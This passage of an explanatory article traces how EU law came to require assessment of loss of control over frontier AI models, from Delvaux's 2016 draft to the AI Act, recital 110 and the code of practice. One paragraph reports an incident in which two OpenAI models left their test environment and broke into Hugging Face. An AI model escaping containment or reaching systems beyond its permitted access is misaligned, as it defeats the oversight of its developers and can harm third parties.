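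The Act also generally does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. Under the code, companies should begin assessing a model during development. But a company that keeps its most powerful model for its own use and never sells it in Europe may have no duty to do so, even though the danger Delvaux described did not depend on a sale.

### Enforcement by December 2026

The rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* sets out, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros therefore risks a fine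 of up to 600 million euros. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These requests are not penalties. The office is also small for the job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts its evaluation unit, which has to judge the work of some of the richest companies in the world, at 36 people.

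An incident just before the powers took effect showed how much the office depends on what companies tell it. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post and wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, which might help it learn of the next such incident sooner.

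The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It did not postpone the rules on systemic risk. The high-risk rules contain the Act's nearest equivalent to the kill switch in Delvaux's draft. Under Article 14, the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. So the EU already requires an assessment of whether people could lose control of a frontier model, but the stop-button rule will not apply to high-risk systems used by banks or employers until December 2027.

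### From a recital to a duty

The three texts differ in legal force even more than in wording.

| | Draft report, recital I (2016) | AI Act, recital 110 (2024) | AI Act, Article 55, with the code (2024 and 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | AI surpasses people, who may lose control and perhaps their survival | A model does not do what people intend and they cannot control it | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
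| Who approved it | Nobody; one member wrote it and her committee cut it | The Parliament and the Council | The Parliament and the Council passed the Act; the Commission and member states endorsed the code |
| Who has to act | Nobody | Nobody directly | Providers of the most capable models |
| Consequence of ignoring it | None | A court may reject a reading of the law that conflicts with it | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal from the market |

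A recital imposes no duties, but courts and regulators use it to interpret the articles that do, as the unofficial AI Act guide *Recitals* explains. If a company argued that loss of control was science fiction and fell outside its legal duty to assess systemic risk, the AI Office could cite recital 110. Delvaux's recital could not be used this way because there was no law for it to interpret.

The code is less binding than the table suggests. In a joint statement on its safety chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs described the code as a voluntary tool for meeting binding obligations. A company may refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and show by other means that it complies with Article 55. If that company's assessment left out loss of control, the AI Office would have to decide whether it was good enough. Even for signatories, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with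 the Act.

### Did the 2016 warning lead to the later rules?

A chain of citations connects the AI Act to the robotics resolution of February 2017. The Act's recitals cite the Parliament's ethics resolution of October 2020, which lists the robotics resolution among its sources. But the chain goes back only to the adopted text, which does not contain the warning about superhuman AI. At most, it could have carried forward the demand for human control in paragraph 3, which had a different origin.

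The wording of recital 110 suggests other sources. The recital cites "international approaches", and its phrase about control and human intent is almost identical to one in the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU and 28 countries signed at a summit on AI safety in Britain in November 2023. Its mention of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'" matches the wording of the G7 countries' code of conduct for AI developers, published by Japan's foreign ministry. Both texts date from the weeks before the final negotiations on the Act. By then, ChatGPT had been out for a year and many prominent AI researchers had publicly warned of extinction, so EU negotiators did not need a seven-year-old draft to learn about the danger.

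Some people also link the earlier and later texts, though these links prove little. Häggström spoke to the Parliament's committee in 2016 and helped Metzinger in 2019, but both times most of what either man is known to have wanted was left out. The most surprising link is Marietje Schaake. In October 2016 she was one of three liberals who proposed deleting recital I, yet Samwald and colleagues list her as one of the three chairs responsible for the code's safety chapter, which makes assessing loss of control compulsory. She may have changed her mind about the danger, or she may always have thought it belonged in a text on advanced models but not in one on civil law. Her working group dealt with how companies govern risk internally, so the choice of the four risks was probably not hers in particular.

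No EU text on general-purpose models is known to cite Delvaux's draft, and nobody involved in writing the rules has publicly credited it. Most likely, the same worry reached Brussels twice, separately: first through a few researchers and a rapporteur mainly interested in liability, and later through governments, when products were already on the market.

### From "a few decades" to "next year"

EU officials now speak about superhuman AI more freely than the Parliament did in 2017. In her State of the Union address to the Parliament in September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted a statement by AI researchers and company heads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The Commission's July 2025 press release announcing the code of practice, quoted by the security professionals' association ASIS International, gave "loss of control over the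 model" as an example of systemic risk.

The expected timescale has shrunk even faster. In May 2025, von der Leyen told a conference on the EU budget that the officials who negotiated the budget then in force had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. She now expected it in 2026. Delvaux's "few decades", counted from 2016, also runs to about 2050, so the timescale her colleagues dropped as too definite was apparently close to the one the Commission later assumed.

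Von der Leyen used her forecast to argue for a more flexible budget, not to warn about safety. She also predicted only that AI would approach human reasoning, which is a lower bar than surpassing human intellect. A group of scientists later asked her to withdraw the forecast, objecting that it relied on statements by the heads of AI companies, who benefit when people believe their products will soon equal humans.

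Under the code, each of those companies must now estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far, for loss of control and for each of the other three risks. The estimate can be a range of years or a set of probabilities, but the company must explain its assumptions. The AI Office receives the estimates in full, while the public may get only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.
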